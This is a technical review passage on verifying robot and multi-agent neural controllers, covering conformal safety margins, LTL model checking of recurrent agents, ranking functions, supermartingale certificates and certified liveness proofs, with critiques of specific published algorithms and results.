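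Their solution is to change the robot's behaviour gradually and add a margin for each change. They assume a known limit on how much other agents react to a change in the robot's commands, and another on how much the commands change when the margin does. Multiplying these limits gives a number κ. If the old margin was r and calibration under the old behaviour gives q, the new margin r′ has to satisfy

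r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

When q is smaller than r and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others with κ = 0.6 and a starting margin of 8 m. The first calibration gave about 1.31 m, so the new margin was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the margin had fallen to about 1.02 m. The proof that the margin converges requires κ below 1/3, so the proof does not cover this experiment.

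The other experiment paired a simulated car with a pedestrian, and the researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored the pedestrian's reactions. With the extra margin, the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region at the target rate of 90%. When the researchers recalibrated without the margin, this rate fell almost to zero in the early updates. Leaving the region means that the guarantee has failed, though not necessarily that there was a collision.

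The quadcopter results are weaker evidence for the extra margin, since every method tested avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters having been trained to avoid collisions. They also calculated a separate 90% bound for each of the five and used the largest. This guarantees 90% for any one quadcopter, but only 50% for all five at once. Scoring each run by its worst prediction error would have avoided this problem.

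### Weaker guarantees for changing conditions

Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as denser traffic. Rahaman and colleagues address this with a diffusion model that generates calibration data instead of plans. The robot briefly observes how fast others are moving sideways. The model generates 500 to 1,000 prediction errors typical of such traffic, and the robot calculates its margin from them. This keeps each planning step under half a second.

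Because generated errors differ somewhat from real ones, the method adds an extra margin based on a bound on the difference. The researchers tested it in ten simulated environments with two moving obstacles. They had trained the diffusion model on five of these environments. With the extra margin, the predicted regions met the 90% target in all ten, and almost every run was safe. Without the margin, some runs were unsafe when the robot followed its initial plan with no feedback. Replanning prevented many collisions even where the regions failed, so a low collision rate does not show that a conformal guarantee holds.

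The difficulty is finding the bound on the difference, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is impossible without prior knowledge. They estimate the bound from a few trajectories in the new environment or, if there are none, from similar environments. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) instead has the robot adjust its margin as it moves. Roughly, the margin grows after a prediction error that exceeds it and shrinks after a run of successes. This requires no bound on the change, but it controls only the long-run average error rate. A robot with a 5% error rate over 1,000 steps could make all 50 errors in a row.

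| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | New runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | The chosen probability for the next run |
| Robust version (Rahaman and colleagues) | A correct bound on how much conditions have changed | The chosen probability for any change within the bound, with wider margins |
| Gradual updates (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | Correct limits on reactions, and a first policy known to be safe | The chosen probability after each update, at a stated confidence |
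| Adaptive version | The robot can observe its errors | A long-run average error rate |

### An average over situations

Even when the data are exchangeable, an ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average across situations. Suppose 95% of a robot's runs go through quiet corridors and 5% through a crowded doorway. If the robot is always safe in the corridors and never in the doorway, it still meets a 95% guarantee.

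The same limit applies when the uncertainty is in the robot itself. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), the score measures how far the robot's true trajectory departs from a simplified model's prediction, and the planner tightens its constraints by the calibrated amount. The guarantee is for a new planning problem drawn at random from a distribution, so it can hold overall even if the planner usually fails on one particular kind of problem.

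Engineers can calibrate separately for the doorway, which takes at least 19 doorway runs for δ = 0.05. Rahaman and colleagues similarly calibrate for the traffic the robot has just observed. But finer categories leave less data in each, and an exact situation, with the same people in the same places, never recurs. Trials alone therefore can't give a useful guarantee for every individual situation.

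A reachable-set proof covers every case within its bounds, however rare, but it needs a bound on how people move. If a conformal margin supplies that bound, the combined claim holds only with the probability of the conformal part, and only on average across situations.

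## How can neural agents be checked against a property with no time limit?

The delivery robot has to keep returning to its charger for as long as it is in service. Trials can't establish this because every trial ends, and neither can the reachable sets of Nath and colleagues, which cover only a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues developed a framework for checking such properties for one or more neural agents. Its three methods are following paths for a fixed number of steps, searching for a path that repeats, and searching for a set of states that the system can never leave. Each method works only in some cases, and no method could work in all of them.

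### Several agents as one system

In their model, the environment has a state x, such as the positions and speeds of two delivery robots and the people around them. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ(x), which may leave things out. Its network rᵢ combines the observation with the agent's memory hᵢ and produces an action and a new memory:

rᵢ(oᵢ(x), hᵢ) = (aᵢ, hᵢ′)

The environment then moves to one of several possible next states:

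x′ ∈ τ(x, a₁, …, aₛ)

The set τ contains everything the model permits, such as every amount of wheel slip up to 5 cm. It has no probabilities, so a property is true only if it holds for every permitted slip, however rare.

Memory is useful when observations are incomplete. In one of the experiments, an agent has to swing a pendulum upright, and it sees the position of the pendulum's free end but not how fast that end is moving. A pendulum halfway up looks the same whether it is rising or falling. A network with memory can distinguish the two by comparing the current position with earlier ones.

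For verification, the agents and their environment form one system whose state s consists of x and all the agents' memories. If the environment has 8 variables and two robots have 20 memory values each, s is a list of 48 numbers. The three methods work the same way for one agent or ten, but each extra agent adds variables and neurons to the problem.

The framework requires every part of the system to be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks already are. The physics of a pendulum involves sines and cosines, so Hosseini and colleagues replace these with linear pieces. A proof about the approximation applies to the original system only if the model also accounts for the approximation error. This error matters more without a time limit, because small errors at each step can keep building up.

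### What a time limit changes

A solver can always determine whether a bounded property holds. "Next" can move inside "and", "or" and "not" without changing a formula's meaning, so any bounded formula reduces to a combination of statements such as "at step 7, d ≥ 1". The solver then uses the exact mixed-integer encoding to run a finite search for a single path that violates the formula.

The solver has to treat the formula as a whole. In the earlier example, the planner's margins for being at the dock were 0.1 + z at step 3 and 0.1 − z at step 4. Every plan is at the dock at one or both of these steps, but neither step works for every plan. The published proof of decidability decides an "or" formula by deciding its two parts separately, and this example shows that the separate answers are not enough. The theorem is still correct, because a single search for a path that violates both parts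 can decide the formula.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification against unbounded properties is undecidable in an appendix to the full version of their paper, using a 2018 theorem by Chen and colleagues. Proofs of such results usually show in detail how a recurrent network can imitate any computer program.

Two stacks of bits and a finite list of instructions are enough to run any program, and a single number can store a whole stack. Let 0 stand for the empty stack. To put a bit b on top of a stack s, the network computes

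s′ = s/4 + (2b + 1)/4

Pushing 0 onto the empty stack gives 0.25, and then pushing 1 gives 0.8125. To read the top bit, the network computes 4s − 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, which takes two ReLUs. For 0.8125 this gives 1.25, which is clipped to 1. To remove the top bit, b, the network computes 4s − (2b + 1), which returns the stack to 0.25. Further ReLUs can select which operation to carry out, so the network executes one instruction per time step.

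Let the agent output 0 until the program finishes and 1 from then on, and let the environment copy this output into a variable x. The formula ◇(x ≥ 1) is true exactly when the program finishes. A verifier that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Reachability is undecidable even for agents without memory, since the environment can store the numbers instead. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved this for agents that run an ordinary feed-forward network in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. They also studied a bounded logic that can describe what happens in some possible futures or in all of them. Checking properties in this logic is decidable, but at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

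### Following paths for a fixed number of steps

The simplest way to handle an unbounded property is to check a bounded version of it. If every path reaches the dock within 20 steps, every path reaches it eventually. If one path brings the robot within 0.8 m of a person at step 7, the robot does not always keep its distance. This approach and its extensions below are called bounded model checking.

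A 20-step check can't settle the opposite cases. A robot that has kept its distance for 20 steps may come too close at step 21, and a path that has not reached the dock by step 20 may still get there later.

An "until" formula is proved if the dock comes into reach in time on every path, and refuted if the condition that should hold until then fails too early on some path. LTL also has a "release" operator. The formula ψ R φ requires φ to be true up to and including the first moment when ψ is true, or forever if ψ never becomes true. For example, it can require the cargo door to stay shut until the robot has arrived at the dock, without requiring the robot to arrive.

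The table shows what each method can establish, according to Hosseini and colleagues. Any of the methods may also end without an answer.

| Property | Fixed number of steps | Repeating path | Inductive invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always φ | Refute | – | Prove |
| Eventually φ | Prove | Refute | Refute |
| ψ until φ | Prove or refute | Refute | Refute |
| ψ releases φ | Prove or refute | Refute | Prove |

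### Looking for a path that repeats

To refute "eventually at the dock", we need an infinite path that never reaches the dock. A lasso is a finite description of such a path. Suppose the delivery robot finds a door closed, drives back to the lift, waits, and tries again. If the system is in exactly the same state at step 30 as at step 10 and the robot has not reached the dock, the steps from 10 to 30 can repeat forever, because the environment can make the same choices again.

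A state includes the agents' memories, so a robot that counts its failed attempts is in a different state when it returns to the lift, and it may take another route the third time.

The published algorithm starts with P₀, the set of initial states in which the goal φ is not met. It computes each later set, Pₜ, from the one before it. Pₜ contains the states that the system can reach at step t without having met the goal. If Pₜ overlaps any earlier set, the algorithm reports that "eventually φ" is false.

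This test is wrong. For example, suppose a system has one variable that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at every step, x′ = x + 1. The property ◇(x ≥ 10) is true because every path reaches 10 within ten steps. But P₀ = [0, 1] and P₁ = [1, 2] both contain 1, so the algorithm would stop after one step and report the property as false.

The overlap comes from different paths. A path that starts at 1 is at 1 at step 0, and a path that starts at 0 reaches 1 at step 1, but no path visits 1 twice. The paper's correctness argument assumes that a shared state gives a single path that returns to it. The full and conference versions contain the same test, so it is not a misprint in one of them.

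Fixing the starting state doesn't solve the problem if the environment is nondeterministic. If x starts at 0 and can grow by either 1 or 2 at each step, it can equal 2 after one step or after two, even though it never returns to an earlier value. The test is correct for a deterministic system with one starting state, where each Pₜ contains at most one state. Memory makes accidental overlaps less likely, since two states have to agree in every memory value, but it does not rule them out.

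The repair is easy because the exact encoding already contains a separate copy of the state for every step. The solver should look for one path s(0), …, s(t) that never meets the goal and satisfies

s(t) = s(t′) for some t′ < t

For the growing variable, x(t) is always x(t′) + t − t′, so the solver finds no such path and the algorithm correctly gives no answer. The program Vern may already run this stricter test. Its source code would show whether it does, which matters for any refutation of an "eventually" property that Vern reports.

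The procedure for "release" similarly mixes up paths. It first looks for a lasso on which ψ is never true, then for a step at which φ is false, without requiring both on the same path. Suppose a delivery robot can either start at its charger and stay there forever with its door shut, or start at the dock with its door shut and open it one step later. Both paths satisfy "the door stays shut until the robot has arrived". The procedure would still report a violation, because it would find a lasso that never reaches the dock and, on the other path, a step with the door open. A correct refutation needs a single path on which the door opens before the robot has arrived, and a search over a fixed number of steps can find such a path without a lasso.

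These errors can make lasso search reject a system that meets its requirements, but they do not make it approve a faulty one, because it never reports a property as proved.

Even a correct lasso search can miss violations when states are real-valued, because an infinite path may never repeat a state. In a system with finitely many states, every infinite path eventually revisits a state, so a deep enough search finds a lasso if there is one. But if x is real-valued, starts at 1 and halves at every step, the property ◇(x ≤ 0) is false, yet there is no lasso because x never takes the same value twice.

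### Finding a set that the system cannot leave

Proving that a property φ always holds, written □φ, takes an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set satisfies φ, then □φ is true.

In the small recurrent network from earlier, the output z starts at 0 and stays there, because no step adds a positive amount and the ReLU turns negative values into 0. The set where z = 0 is therefore an invariant, which proves that z ≤ 2 for all time. Encoding 1,000 steps would take 3,000 ReLUs and would not cover step 1,001, whereas the invariant proof requires encoding only one step, with three ReLUs.

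Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants from two directions. The search for a minimal invariant starts from the initial states and computes which states the system can reach at each step. If a step adds no new states, the union of the sets so far is an invariant, and the algorithm checks whether it satisfies φ. For the small network, the search ends after one step because z is still 0. It has to use the exact encoding, because with linear bounds the range of z keeps growing and every step appears to add new states.

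The search for a maximal invariant starts with every state in the model and computes where those states can lead. If every state reached after t steps satisfies φ, so will every later state of the real system, and only the steps before t remain to be checked. This search fails on the small network. If z started at 100 and both inputs stayed at 0, z would remain 100 forever, so the set of reachable states never shrinks to z ≤ 2.

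The halving variable shows the opposite case. Suppose the model allows x between −8 and 8, the system starts at 1, and we want to prove that x never exceeds 2. The minimal search keeps producing new values: 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The maximal search shrinks the interval to [−4, 4] and then to [−2, 2], which completes the proof.

For a system that only halves x, neither search can prove that x is always greater than 0. The minimal search never ends, and the maximal search always keeps some negative values. Finding the obvious invariant, 0 < x ≤ 1, would prove that x stays positive and also refute ◇(x ≤ 0), which lasso search cannot do. So none of the three methods, as published, gives an answer about this system.

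The printed pseudocode also tests φ only from step 1 onwards, so it never checks the starting states. A robot that starts 0.8 m from a person, moves to 1.5 m and stays there would pass a test for "always at least 1 m". This looks like an oversight, because the definition in the text requires every state in the invariant to satisfy φ, but a verifier implemented as printed would be unsound.

Before the 2025 paper, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) presented an algorithm for unbounded "always" properties of recurrent agents in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. It takes the safe region as the candidate invariant, computes every action the agent could choose inside it, and checks whether the next state stays inside. This is quick, but many safe systems fail the check. For example, a robot driving towards a person at 1 m/s from 1.1 m away is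 inside the safe region but will leave it a moment later, so the check fails even if the robot could never reach that state from its real starting states. The 2025 paper's claim to verify unbounded properties "for the first time" therefore needs some qualification. Its extension to several agents and all LTL operators is new, and so are its experiments on unbounded properties, because the 2023 paper is a short abstract with no experiments on them.

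The methods can also be combined for nested formulas, such as the charger requirement □◇(c ≤ 0.5). Suppose a verifier finds an invariant and proves, by following paths for a fixed number of steps, that the robot reaches the charger within 40 steps from every state in the invariant. The robot is still in the invariant after each visit, so it always returns within another 40 steps. To refute the requirement, the verifier can look for a lasso that starts from any reachable state and avoids the charger. A robot that makes one delivery and then breaks down at the dock has such a lasso, even though it started at its charger.

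This kind of proof gives a deadline, which is 40 steps in the example. If the robot always returns but with no fixed time limit, the proof needs something else, such as a ranking function, which measures the remaining work.

### Experiments with one agent

Hosseini and colleagues tested the framework on four simulated tasks, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per problem. Only two of the tasks involve properties without a time limit, and both tasks have a single agent.

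| Task | Agents | Property | Time limit in the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 1 | The pole always stays balanced | None |
| Pendulum | 1 | The pendulum eventually gets close to upright | None |
| Lunar Lander | 1 | The craft's tilt is below a limit at step t | Up to 10 steps |
| Simple Spread | 2 or 4 | The first agent keeps returning to a landmark, or reaches one and stays | Time bounds of up to 9 steps |

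In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. The property requires that the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre and that the pole's tilt never exceeds a given limit, although the formula as printed limits the tilt in only one direction. The table gives the running time, with the search depth in brackets.

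| Controller | Limit 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 neurons | Refuted, 2.7 s (2) | Refuted, 2.3 s (1) | Refuted, 2.0 s (1) | Refuted, 2.3 s (1) |
| One layer of 32 | Proved, 41.3 s (3) | Timed out | Stopped after 7,571 s (8) | Timed out |
| Two layers of 16 | Proved, 9.8 s (1) | Proved, 5.3 s (1) | Proved, 9.3 s (1) | Proved, 11.7 s (2) |

If these results are right, the two-layer controller keeps the pole within 4.5° forever, and the program proved this in less than ten seconds. But some entries are hard to reconcile with the algorithm.

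For the 32-neuron controller, the proof at 4.5° came from a minimal invariant, a set that depends only on where the system can go and not on the tilt limit. The same three steps should therefore have settled the other limits, but two runs timed out. The run at 9° stopped at depth 8 without an invariant, which means a refutation in the algorithm as printed. That would contradict the proof at 4.5°, because a pole that never tilts past 4.5° can't tilt past 9°.

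Three of the proofs for the two-layer controller came from maximal invariants at depth 1. At that depth, the printed algorithm checks whether every state in the model satisfies the requirement. This test should fail, because the paper gives the cart's range as 4.8 units either side of the centre and the requirement permits only 1. The program may have used a smaller state space or a different test. These proofs need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

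In the Pendulum task, the agent applies a limited torque to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The property is that the free end eventually reaches a given height, where a height of 1 means fully upright. The table gives running times and depths.

| Controller | Height 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 neurons | 60 s (15) | 32 s (13) | 86 s (19) | 183 s (20) |
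| One layer of 20 | 2,156 s (19) | 6,903 s (20) | 5,314 s (20) | 6,012 s (20) |
| Two layers of 10 | 8,626 s (18) | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

The search had a maximum depth of 20. In five of the twelve cases it ended earlier because it had found a proof or a violation. Hosseini and colleagues describe the smallest controller as the worst of the three. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases, so every answer required the exact encoding. Doubling the layer from 10 to 20 neurons made the runs about 30 to 200 times slower.

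The depths reported for the smallest controller make sense only if the program did not try depths in order or the published table contains an error. The search settled the 0.90 target at depth 13. If it proved that every path reaches 0.90, it should also have proved the easier target of 0.85 by then, but that took until depth 15. If it instead found a path that never reaches 0.90, the same path never reaches 0.95, but that case took until depth 19. Any refutations for this controller also depend on the lasso test.

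The speed comparison uses Lunar Lander, the bounded problem described earlier. It includes two older methods, one by Hosseini and Lomuscio and the other RNSVerify, the unrolling tool introduced in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019). With the tightest tilt limit, 6°, the times in seconds were as follows.

| Step | RNSVerify (2019) | Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) | Hosseini and colleagues (2025) |
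|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | Under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | Timed out | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | Timed out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The new method was faster than its predecessor in every case. Its advantage was very large in the first few steps, but from step 5 to step 8 it was only 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast across all three tilt limits.

### Experiments with two and four agents

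In Simple Spread, agents move around a plane and must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues used two versions, one with two agents and two landmarks and one with four of each. Each agent sees the positions of all agents and landmarks, and its controller has two recurrent layers of eight neurons. The agents can start anywhere in a square two units wide.

Both properties concern only the first agent, and neither mentions collisions. Let A mean that this agent is within 0.1 of a landmark. One formula requires it to keep returning, and the other requires it to reach a landmark and stay:

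ξₜ = □≤ₜ ◇≤ₜ A

χₜ = ◇≤ₜ □≤ₜ A

The subscripts limit each operator to t steps, with t from 0 to 9. Because the operators are nested, the formulas for t = 9 concern states up to step 18.

The paper reports that χₜ is true and ξₜ is false for both group sizes. These results can't both be right, because reaching a landmark and staying there implies returning to it. Take t = 3. If χ₃ is true, there is a step i between 0 and 3 such that the agent is at a landmark from step i to step i + 3. For ξ₃ to be true, the agent must visit a landmark between step j and step j + 3 for every j from 0 to 3. Since i and j differ by at most 3, the two stretches always share a step at which the agent is at a landmark. The same argument works for every t.

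The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the two formulas. Its text describes "reaches and remains" first and "always eventually reaches" second, but the formulas appear in the opposite order. If we swap them back, the first agent keeps returning to a landmark but doesn't always stay at one, which is consistent. But this still can't be true for every t, because at t = 0 both formulas require only that the agent starts at a landmark, and most starting positions are nowhere near one.

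The paper gives a method for verifying unbounded properties of several agents, but reports no experiment that uses it for this. Larger time bounds would also take much longer to check, because verification time grew almost exponentially with t.

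## How can it be proved that a goal is always reached eventually?

Hosseini and colleagues prove "eventually" by following all paths for a fixed number of steps, which works only if one number is enough for every path. If the counter from the previous section, x′ = x + 1, can start anywhere at or below 0, it always reaches 10, so ◇(x ≥ 10) is true. But starting at −90 takes 100 steps and starting at −990 takes 1,000, so no fixed number covers every start. An inductive invariant doesn't help either, because it shows that the system stays inside a set, which is also true of a system that never moves.

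A ranking function, which measures the remaining work, can prove that the goal is always reached eventually. It is never negative before the system reaches the goal, and it falls by at least some fixed positive amount at every step until then. For the counter, 10 − x is a ranking function because it falls by 1 at each step until x reaches 10. If x starts at −990, the function starts at 1,000, so the goal is at most 1,000 steps away. The deadline depends on the start, but the proof only has to examine a single step. Examining one step also takes less work than unrolling when all starts share a deadline. If the counter started between −1,000 and 0, unrolling would need 1,010 copies of the system.

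The fixed amount is necessary for real-valued states. The halving variable from the previous section decreases at every step but never reaches 0, because each decrease is smaller than the last.

### Goals that the system must reach again and again

The delivery robot must keep returning to its charger forever, so a measure that decreases to its minimum only once is not enough. The standard method is to look for violations instead. A path violates □◇(c ≤ 0.5) exactly when there is a step after which the robot is never at the charger.

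A Büchi automaton can recognise such paths. It is a machine with finitely many states, some of them marked, that reads a path one step at a time. For this formula it needs two states, "start" and "away", and only "away" is marked. From "start" it can stay or move to "away" at any step. Once in "away", it stays there as long as the robot is not at the charger, and if the robot arrives, that run ends. The automaton accepts a path if at least one run visits a marked state infinitely often, which here means that the robot eventually stays away from the charger for good. Programs can build such an automaton for any LTL formula.

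The verifier then runs the robot and the automaton together. Each state of this product pairs a robot state with an automaton state. The robot meets its requirement if no path of the product visits a marked state infinitely often. To prove this, we need a ranking function on the pairs that never rises and that falls at every step from a marked state.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties again. One requirement is that the buffer is full again and again. In the marked state, which stands for "never full again", the ranking function is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. It is 8 when the buffer is empty, falls to 1 when the buffer is full, and then jumps to 14. The jump is harmless because no run can continue in the marked state once the buffer is full.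 In the start state the function is always 14, so moving to the marked state never raises it.

### Training a network to be the proof

Finding a ranking function by hand is difficult for a large system, so Giacobbe and colleagues train a small neural network to be one. They use this network as the certificate when verifying a digital circuit.

They first simulate the circuit and the automaton from random states and record every step. For each recorded step, training penalises

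ReLU(V(next) − V(now) + ε·m)

where V is the network's output, ε is a small positive margin, and m is 1 if the current state is marked and 0 otherwise. A total penalty of zero means that the ranking conditions hold on all the recorded steps. The researchers then round the network's weights to fixed-point numbers, and a solver searches all possible steps of the circuit for one that breaks the conditions. If the solver finds such a step, it goes into the training data and training resumes. If there is none, the proof is complete, however the network was trained.

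Giacobbe and colleagues tested this on 194 problems from ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per problem. Their ranking networks had two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. The method solved 180 problems, while a leading commercial tool solved 156 and two academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, solved 117 and 57 respectively. The method took between 18 seconds and about four hours on the problems it solved, and checking the networks usually took longer than training them.

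The neural method's speed advantage appears on larger circuits. On the smallest version of one counter design, nuXmv took 0.3 seconds and the neural method took 18, but on a larger version nuXmv took 12,935 seconds and the neural method took 299. Counterexamples led to retraining in only four problems, so random simulation was nearly always enough to find a good candidate. Training failed on all ten problems from a display controller because the penalty never reached zero. A variant with one network for all the automaton's states solved nine of those ten, but only 39% of the full set of problems.

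### When progress depends on chance

Suppose the delivery robot gets through a heavy door with probability 1/2 on each attempt. On one path it fails forever, so "eventually through the door" is false under the strict definition, and no ranking function exists. But that path has probability zero. To prove that the robot gets through with probability one, we need a function that only has to fall on average. Let V be 2 outside the door and 0 inside. The expected value of V after an attempt is 1, so V falls by 1 on average.

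A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends this idea to certify all ω-regular properties, which include every LTL formula. It replaces the Büchi automaton, whose free choices can't be assigned probabilities, with a deterministic Streett automaton, which has only one possible move at each step. The Streett automaton has pairs of sets (A, B), and for each pair a path must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For the charger requirement, A contains every state and B contains the states at the charger. The certificate is a non-negative function that falls on average by a fixed amount in A outside B, may rise by a limited amount in B, and never rises on average elsewhere.

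In one example, x starts at 100 and at each step becomes 0.5x + w, where w is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The requirement is that x never drops below −1 before it settles for good between −1 and 1. The certificate is x + 1 until x enters that range and 0 afterwards. While x is at least 1, the certificate falls by at least 0.5 per step on average, so x must enter the range. A separate invariant shows that x never drops below −0.2 and, once in the range, never rises above 0.9. Because the noise is so small, unrolling the system for seven steps would also prove that x enters the range.

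The researchers solved 11 benchmarks in 0.09 to 28.93 seconds each, using linear certificates. The systems were small, such as random walks and the temperature of one room. In one benchmark, the solver also had to design a thermostat that eventually keeps the room within 3 K of 295 K, which it did in 4.1 seconds. With the settings it found, the temperature settles around 294.5 K and noise can move it by at most 2.4 K, so it stays just above the lower limit of 292 K.

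These certificates don't exist for every system that meets its requirement. A robot that steps left or right at random along an endless corridor returns to its charger with probability one, but its expected return time is infinite, so no non-negative function can fall by a fixed amount on average at every step until the robot returns. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer certificates are complete for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which includes this corridor. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the condition that the function is never negative, which substantially raised the success rate of automatic searches. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) proves that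 a formula holds with at least a stated probability, which is useful when probability one can't be achieved.

Abate, Contro and colleagues obtain certificates from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to collect rewards. The value function gives the expected total reward from each state, with later rewards discounted. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step once it reaches a goal, where it stays, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The highest possible value is 10. Subtracting the robot's value from 10 gives 0 at the goal, 1 one step away, 1.9 two steps away and 2.71 three steps away. This difference falls as the robot approaches the goal, so it can serve as a certificate. It falls by less per step when the robot is further from the goal, so the theorem requires a bound on the expected time to the goal.

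They tested the idea on a slippery 20 × 20 grid with eight formulas. The certificates were valid for all eight controllers that met their formulas and invalid for all eight that did not, and an established probabilistic model checker confirmed these results. The grid was small enough to calculate the value function exactly. In continuous states, a neural network would have to approximate it, and the researchers leave that case for future work.

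### Turning liveness into safety

In a finite system, a verifier can avoid ranking functions by turning the liveness property into a safety property. For the charger requirement, the verifier adds a second copy of the state variables and lets the system save its current state there at any step. The new property is that the system never returns to the saved state without visiting the charger in between. Since every infinite path of a finite system repeats a state, the safety property is true exactly when the liveness property is.

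With continuous states, the reduction fails for the same reason that lasso search can miss violations, but it can produce a false proof, which is worse than a missed violation. The halving variable never returns to a saved value, so the safety check would succeed even though ◇(x ≤ 0) is false.

A related method, k-liveness, tries to prove that no path visits marked states more than k times, raising k until the proof succeeds. Such a proof is also sound for continuous states, but a suitable k may not exist. In the counter example, no single limit on the number of steps spent below 10 holds for all paths.

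*Closure Certificates* (2023) also compares two moments on a path, but without requiring an exact repeat. A closure certificate describes pairs of states in which the second is reachable from the first, whereas a barrier certificate describes the states that a system can reach. Using pairs doubles the number of variables, so a system with three variables needs a function of six variables. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) includes a case study of this size, in which a system must eventually stay in a region.

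Barrier functions can also handle temporal formulas more directly. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Satisfying Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu, Clark and Poovendran, 2023) splits the automaton for the negated formula into separate safety problems and illustrates the method on a multi-agent system. But its formulas describe finite paths, so the method cannot express the charger requirement.

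### Can someone else check the verdict?

A model checker that finds a violation can output a path that anyone can replay, but when it finds a proof, it usually outputs only "yes", so users have to trust a complicated program. *Certifying rlive* (Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta) makes the "yes" answers checkable for rlive, a recent algorithm for finite systems.

The algorithm searches for a reachable marked state, then for another one reachable from there, and so on. If it meets the same marked state twice, it has found a lasso that violates the property. If it can't reach another marked state, the underlying safety checker returns an invariant that proves this. The algorithm stores this invariant, a set of states called a shoal, excludes it from later searches, and backtracks. It has a proof once it has ruled out every reachable marked state.

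The shoals have an order. No step leaves the shoals found so far, and a step from a marked state always leads to an earlier shoal. Suppose a robot crosses rooms 1, 2 and 3 and then stays at the dock, and every state outside the dock is marked. The first shoal could be the dock, the second room 3 and the third room 2. A shoal's number therefore works as a ranking function.

Sindoni and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to prove in general that sets with these properties imply the liveness property. For each new problem, the model checker nuXmv outputs its shoals and a final invariant, and a short script translates them for PVS. PVS then calls the solver Yices to check that the circuit's steps respect these sets. Users no longer have to trust nuXmv, but they still have to trust PVS, Yices and the script. An earlier way of certifying liveness results also required users to trust the reduction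 to safety.

PVS certified 41 of 53 hardware problems that nuXmv had proved within 20 minutes, and ran out of memory on the other 12. Certification almost always took longer than the original proof, mainly because of bookkeeping in PVS. Sindoni and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of rlive to infinite systems, but their certificates don't cover it yet.

Similar certificates could help resolve the doubts about the Cart Pole results in the previous section. If the program output the invariant behind each proof, another solver could check it.

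### Do these proofs cover neural controllers?

The experiments above verify circuits, grids and small dynamical systems, sometimes with a neural network as the certificate. None of them proves an unbounded liveness property of a robot with a neural controller. Learned certificates exist for narrower properties of random systems, such as stability or reaching a target while avoiding danger, and Abate, Giacobbe and Roy cite a 2023 framework that applies them to neural controllers. But Abate, Contro and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no method yet learned supermartingale certificates for all ω-regular properties from data.

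The solver's part of neural model checking could in principle work for the agents of Hosseini and colleagues. Their exact encoding already describes one step of the agents and the environment. If it also included two copies of a ReLU ranking network, one for the state before the step and one for the state after, a solver could search for a step that breaks the ranking conditions. The number of ReLUs would then not depend on how long the robot takes to reach its charger.

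The harder part is finding a ranking function that passes the check. The circuit check covers every state, including those the circuit can never reach. A robot's model may include states from which the robot can't reach its goal, such as being stuck behind a locked door, and no ranking function can be valid there. The verifier would also need an invariant that excludes those states and covers the agents' memories as well as their positions.

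## What do more agents, private information and opposed goals add?

Each robot added alongside the delivery robot has its own position and memory, and a proof has to cover all the combinations. If a robot can be in 10 positions, two robots have 10 × 10 = 100 joint positions, four have 10,000, and ten have 10 billion. With one bit of memory per robot, ten robots have about 10 trillion joint states.

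With real-valued states, a verifier may have to check combinations of active and inactive ReLUs rather than list positions, and the number of combinations still grows rapidly with the number of agents. If each new agent adds 20 undecided ReLUs, it multiplies the number of combinations by about a million. The largest team in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments had four agents.

### Leaving out detail

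Abstraction shrinks a model by removing variables. For example, to prove that two robots never collide, we might drop their battery levels. A robot in the smaller model can then do at any time whatever it could originally do at at least one battery level. The smaller model is therefore an over-approximation, so a proof that it contains no collisions also covers the real robots, but a collision in it may be impossible for them. If real robots can drive fast only on a full battery, the smaller model also lets them drive fast when the battery is nearly empty.

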